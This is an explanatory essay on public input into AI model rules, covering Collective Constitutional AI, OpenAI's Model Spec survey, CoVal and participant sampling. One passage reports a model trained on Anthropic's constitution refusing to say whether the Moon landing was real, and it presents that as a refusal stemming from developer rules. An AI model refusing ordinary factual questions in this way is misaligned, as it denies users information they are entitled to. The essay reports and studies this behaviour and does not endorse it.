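A survey company recruited a sample of 1,002 American adults meant to match the population by age, gender, income and region, though its tools didn't allow matching by race. The researchers screened out people unfamiliar with generative AI, because a pilot without this filter had produced poor data.

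Participants used Polis, an online tool in which people vote on short statements and add their own. The researchers supplied 21 starting statements, seven of which drew on Anthropic's existing constitution. Participants had to vote on at least 30 statements, or on all of them if there were fewer, before writing one. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The researchers then cut the list to 275 statements by removing duplicates, nonsense, hateful statements and demands that a constitution can't meet, such as that the AI report illegal activity.

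To choose among these, software sorted the participants by their votes into two opinion groups, one nearly twice as large as the other. Each statement received a score called *group-aware consensus*, which multiplies the groups' rates of agreement:

$$GAC(s) = \prod_{g} P(\text{agree} \mid g, s)$$

Here *s* is the statement and *g* is each group in turn. If 95% of the larger group and 60% of the smaller one agree with a statement, about 83% of all participants support it, but it scores only 0.57. A statement with 86% support in both groups scores 0.74. The cutoff was 0.723, so only the second statement would enter the constitution. Huang and colleagues chose this cutoff to get 95 separate ideas, the number they had counted in Anthropic's constitution, because they thought a text of similar length would be safer to train on.

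The multiplication gives the smaller group considerable power to block a statement, but the result depends on how many groups the software finds. With three groups and 86% support in each, the score would be 0.64 and the statement would fail.

The researchers merged similar statements and reworded them as instructions for an AI grader, so "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful". They then trained one model on the public constitution and another on Anthropic's. They kept everything else the same, including the human ratings of helpfulness, so any differences between the two models should come from the constitutions.

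Participants agreed on most statements, with a median gap of 75 percentage points between the shares who agreed and disagreed. Anthropic's 2023 announcement of the project gives two examples of statements that were left out because they divided the groups. One put the common good above individual rights, and the other put individual liberty above collective welfare. Selecting for consensus therefore leaves out divisive questions, where it matters most whose preferences a model follows.

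### What the public's rules changed

The two constitutions shared about half of their ideas. The public's version put more emphasis on objectivity, impartiality and accessibility for people with disabilities. It also tended to describe good behaviour, while Anthropic's focused more on behaviour to avoid.

The model trained on the public's rules was about as capable as the one trained on Anthropic's rules. It scored 72.3% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge and language, compared with 72.4% for the Anthropic version, and 85.6% on school mathematics, compared with 85.2%. It also showed less social bias in all nine categories of a standard test, with a particularly large improvement on disability.

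Paid raters also compared the models in conversation and found no clear difference in helpfulness. On a second measure the models differed by only 22 Elo points, which corresponds to the higher-scoring model winning about 53% of comparisons. The paper calls this measure "harmlessness" in one place and "harmfulness" in another, so it isn't clear which model did better.

On OpinionQA, a test of political opinions, the public model's answers were two to three percentage points less representative of every political group, from very conservative to very liberal. Huang and colleagues think this is because the model declined to give an opinion more often, as its impartiality rules encouraged. A model can therefore follow the public's wishes about its behaviour more closely while giving answers that match the public's opinions less. Surveys that compare a chatbot's answers with those of voters can't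 show whether it behaves as the public wants.

The public model wasn't more evasive in general. When asked whether the Moon landing was faked, it explained the evidence that the landing was real, while the model trained on Anthropic's rules refused to answer. The researchers wrote such prompts to bring out differences, so the examples don't show how often the models differed. They do suggest that some refusals came from the developer's rules and that ordinary Americans would have written different rules.

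Neither constitution states what to do when principles conflict, and Huang and colleagues left these trade-offs to the model. They also did not measure how closely the model followed each principle. *C3AI* (2025), a later study of how to write and evaluate constitutions, noted that this question had not yet been investigated.

### OpenAI's survey on the Model Spec

OpenAI began with its own rules and looked for places where the public disagreed with them. It had already run pilot studies with about 1,000 people. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025) says these studies informed some changes that February but did not yet reflect broad perspectives.

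OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (August 2025) describes a survey of about 1,000 people living in 19 countries, about a third of them in the United States. Participants had to be able to read English but could explain their views in their own language.

OpenAI chose prompts on which people might reasonably differ and showed participants four answers to each, three of which it had generated to represent different opinions. Participants, who didn't read the Model Spec, ranked the answers for five to 20 prompts and gave reasons. OpenAI then had a reasoning model, GPT-5 Thinking, rank the same answers according to the Model Spec.

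People agreed with the model's rankings about 80% of the time. OpenAI acknowledges that the model had been trained on human preferences before it was given the Spec, so some of the agreement may reflect that training rather than the Spec. The disagreements clustered around the limits of acceptable speech: political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

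Researchers and AI models turned the disagreements into proposed amendments, which OpenAI then reviewed internally. The table gives the outcomes described in OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025) and LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025).

| Proposal | Decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| State that political content for a broad audience is allowed, whatever its subject | Adopted | It clarified an existing rule |
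| Allow more political content tailored to particular audiences | Not adopted | Risk of targeting individuals on a large scale |
| Allow erotica for consenting adults | Deferred | OpenAI wanted more research and product work on safeguards |

The adopted change only clarified that the "general persuasive political content" the Model Spec already allowed included content about a specific politician, party or campaign. On erotica, the public supported a change that OpenAI had already said it intended to make, but OpenAI did not make it immediately. OpenAI did not adopt the proposal that most clearly went against its policy.

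This pattern suggests the developer's preferences still prevailed, but OpenAI had a fair reason for caution. Participants had judged single answers in isolation, and someone who likes a persuasive message written for farmers may not have considered what happens when a campaign generates a million of them. In its account, the company cited safety and practicality and didn't mention lawsuits. OpenAI also admits that it never asked the participants whether the final proposals matched what they had meant.

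### Asking people for their reasons

OpenAI used the same survey to collect more detailed feedback than rankings. Participants rated possible criteria for a good answer from −10 to 10 and could add their own (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, *CoVal*, 2026). After cleaning, the dataset contained about 15,000 criteria for 986 prompts.

An answer's score depends on which criteria it meets. Before scaling, it is

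$$\sum_{i \in \text{met}} \bar r_i \, n_i^{1/4}$$

where *r̄*<sub>*i*</sub> is the average rating of criterion *i* and *n*<sub>*i*</sub> is the number of people who rated it. A criterion that 16 people rated therefore has twice the weight of one that a single person rated equally highly. Participants never saw each other's additions, so only the author rated each of these. The formula consequently favours the criteria that OpenAI supplied over those that participants thought of themselves.

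A shorter version of the dataset keeps up to four popular and compatible criteria per prompt. For a prompt about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal, two conflicting criteria both had positive average ratings. One left out religious commentary unless the user asked for it, and the other included relevant Islamic context. The shorter version keeps neither. Hitzig and colleagues acknowledge that this version often reflects the dominant perspectives among participants.

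In another prompt, a fictional manager wanted to avoid hiring women without being sued. The short list for that prompt includes a warning about the legal penalties for discrimination. Members of the public supported this warning, though in a chatbot's answer it might look like the work of the developer's lawyers.

The researchers tested the criteria on new answers with 982 people, including 297 who had not taken part before. People preferred the higher-scoring answer a little over 60% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The scores matched the crowd's combined ranking on about three-quarters of comparisons. Such criteria are more useful for describing what a group wants than for predicting one person's choice. OpenAI presents them as a way to diagnose a model's behaviour and warns that a higher score isn't always better, because the crowd's wishes may conflict with safety or intellectual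 freedom.

### Who takes part

Participants' pay is unlikely to stop a large developer from collecting broader feedback. PRISM paid 1,500 people £9 an hour for an average of 70 minutes each, which comes to less than £16,000 before fees and staff time. Lambert puts a typical contract for ordinary preference data at about $500,000. Community Alignment paid participants more than PRISM did, between $28 and $90 an hour. The greater expense would be repeating the work in many languages as models and their answers change.

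Language is a more serious obstacle. PRISM and OpenAI's survey required English, which in many countries favors educated and wealthier people. Community Alignment shows that a developer can collect ratings in Hindi, Portuguese, French and Italian, but those languages still leave out most people in Africa and East Asia. Collective Constitutional AI screened out people who had little contact with AI, although the technology may affect them too.

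All the trials also relied on people who agreed to take part, and a thousand people can't represent the world. Even so, a flawed sample of a thousand is an improvement on the about 40 contractors OpenAI used to train InstructGPT and the roughly 20 people who supplied most of Anthropic's early data. But PRISM's results show that different samples of 100 people can prefer quite different models, so a developer that wants to represent a small group within a country needs many more people than these trials recruited.

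### Uninformed opinions and outvoted minorities

People in a representative sample may have no settled view. A survey participant may never have thought about how a chatbot should treat conspiracy theories, and Ghafouri and colleagues found that some individual participants in PRISM gave the same reply very different scores. Discussion can help people form a view, but the organisers must choose which facts and speakers they hear. It also helps to ask the public only questions they can answer. Members of a random sample can say whether they would want a chatbot to tell them the safe dose of a painkiller, but they have no special knowledge of what that dose is.

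In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: Whose Culture, Whose Values, Whose Perspectives?*, Barman, Lohse and de Regt offer another defence of wide participation, drawn from the philosophy of science. They argue that knowledge is spread among people in different social positions, and that comparing their perspectives exposes errors no single group would notice. For example, accounts of primate societies exaggerated the role of males until more women entered the field and noticed what the females were doing. By this reasoning, many people who each hold a definite view can together produce a balanced result, so individual raters needn't be neutral or well informed about everything.

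That argument works for scientists because they publish their disagreements and answer each other. Training a standard reward model involves neither, so a perspective that exposed an error may be outvoted. Barman, Lohse and de Regt's case for diverse raters is therefore much stronger for training methods that preserve disagreement than for those that average it out.

Public rule-writing has a similar problem. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) welcomes Collective Constitutional AI as a step towards more democratic development, partly because people can read and debate a constitution more easily than the choices of crowdworkers. It also warns that the process involves a kind of majority rule. Group-aware consensus partly addresses this by letting each opinion group block a statement, but it protects only groups that the software detects from their votes. Deaf people, for instance, might be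 scattered across both groups and unable to block anything. Even with a veto, they could only stop harmful principles, not add ones that others are indifferent to.

Kirk and colleagues question whether satisfying preferences is the right goal at all. People may want a chatbot that pretends to be human even if that is bad for them, or one whose answers harm somebody else. Better sampling of raters can't solve this, but the public could help write the limits on what raters may choose.

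### Who controls the questions and the answers

In every trial, the organisers decided what to ask. OpenAI selected the prompts. Huang and colleagues chose the opening statements, removed some of the public's statements, set the cutoff and reworded the rest. They tried to limit their influence by having several people do the merging independently, and they published the data so others could check it. They also doubt that the opening statements mattered much, because only the first voters would have seen mostly those statements.

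Control over the results is harder to defend. In Coyne's authority role, raters must be representative, and the developer probably has to agree to be bound by their judgments. OpenAI did not commit to adopting what participants wanted, and it says that proposals are less likely to be adopted if they would change rules higher in the Model Spec's hierarchy. The public therefore supplied evidence through the survey for decisions that OpenAI still had the authority to make.

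A company has good reasons to keep a veto over dangerous proposals. It has to answer for what its model does, while a thousand anonymous survey participants don't, and it may know about risks that they never saw. Those are weaker reasons to keep an unlimited choice over everything else. A developer could promise in advance to adopt any proposal that reaches a set level of support across groups, unless it publishes a specific reason for refusing. OpenAI has already published reasons for two refusals, but it has not made such a promise.

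### Use in released models

Most of these trials have no documented effect on a flagship chatbot. Kirk and colleagues compared existing models. Zhang and colleagues trained Llama models as an experiment and released their dataset for research, but did not report that Meta used it in a product.

It is less clear whether OpenAI's survey affected a released model. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes the Spec as a shared framework for training, evaluation and governance, so an amendment that came from the public could reach one. But OpenAI's report on the survey doesn't identify any model trained on the revised wording.

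Anthropic has documented the most direct link between public input and a flagship model family. It stated in its 2024 model card for Claude 3 that it had added a principle to Claude's constitution encouraging respect for disability rights, drawn from its research on Collective Constitutional AI. At least one flagship family was therefore trained on a rule with recorded public support. The public's constitution contained 95 ideas, and Anthropic reported adding one principle, which its own staff had selected.
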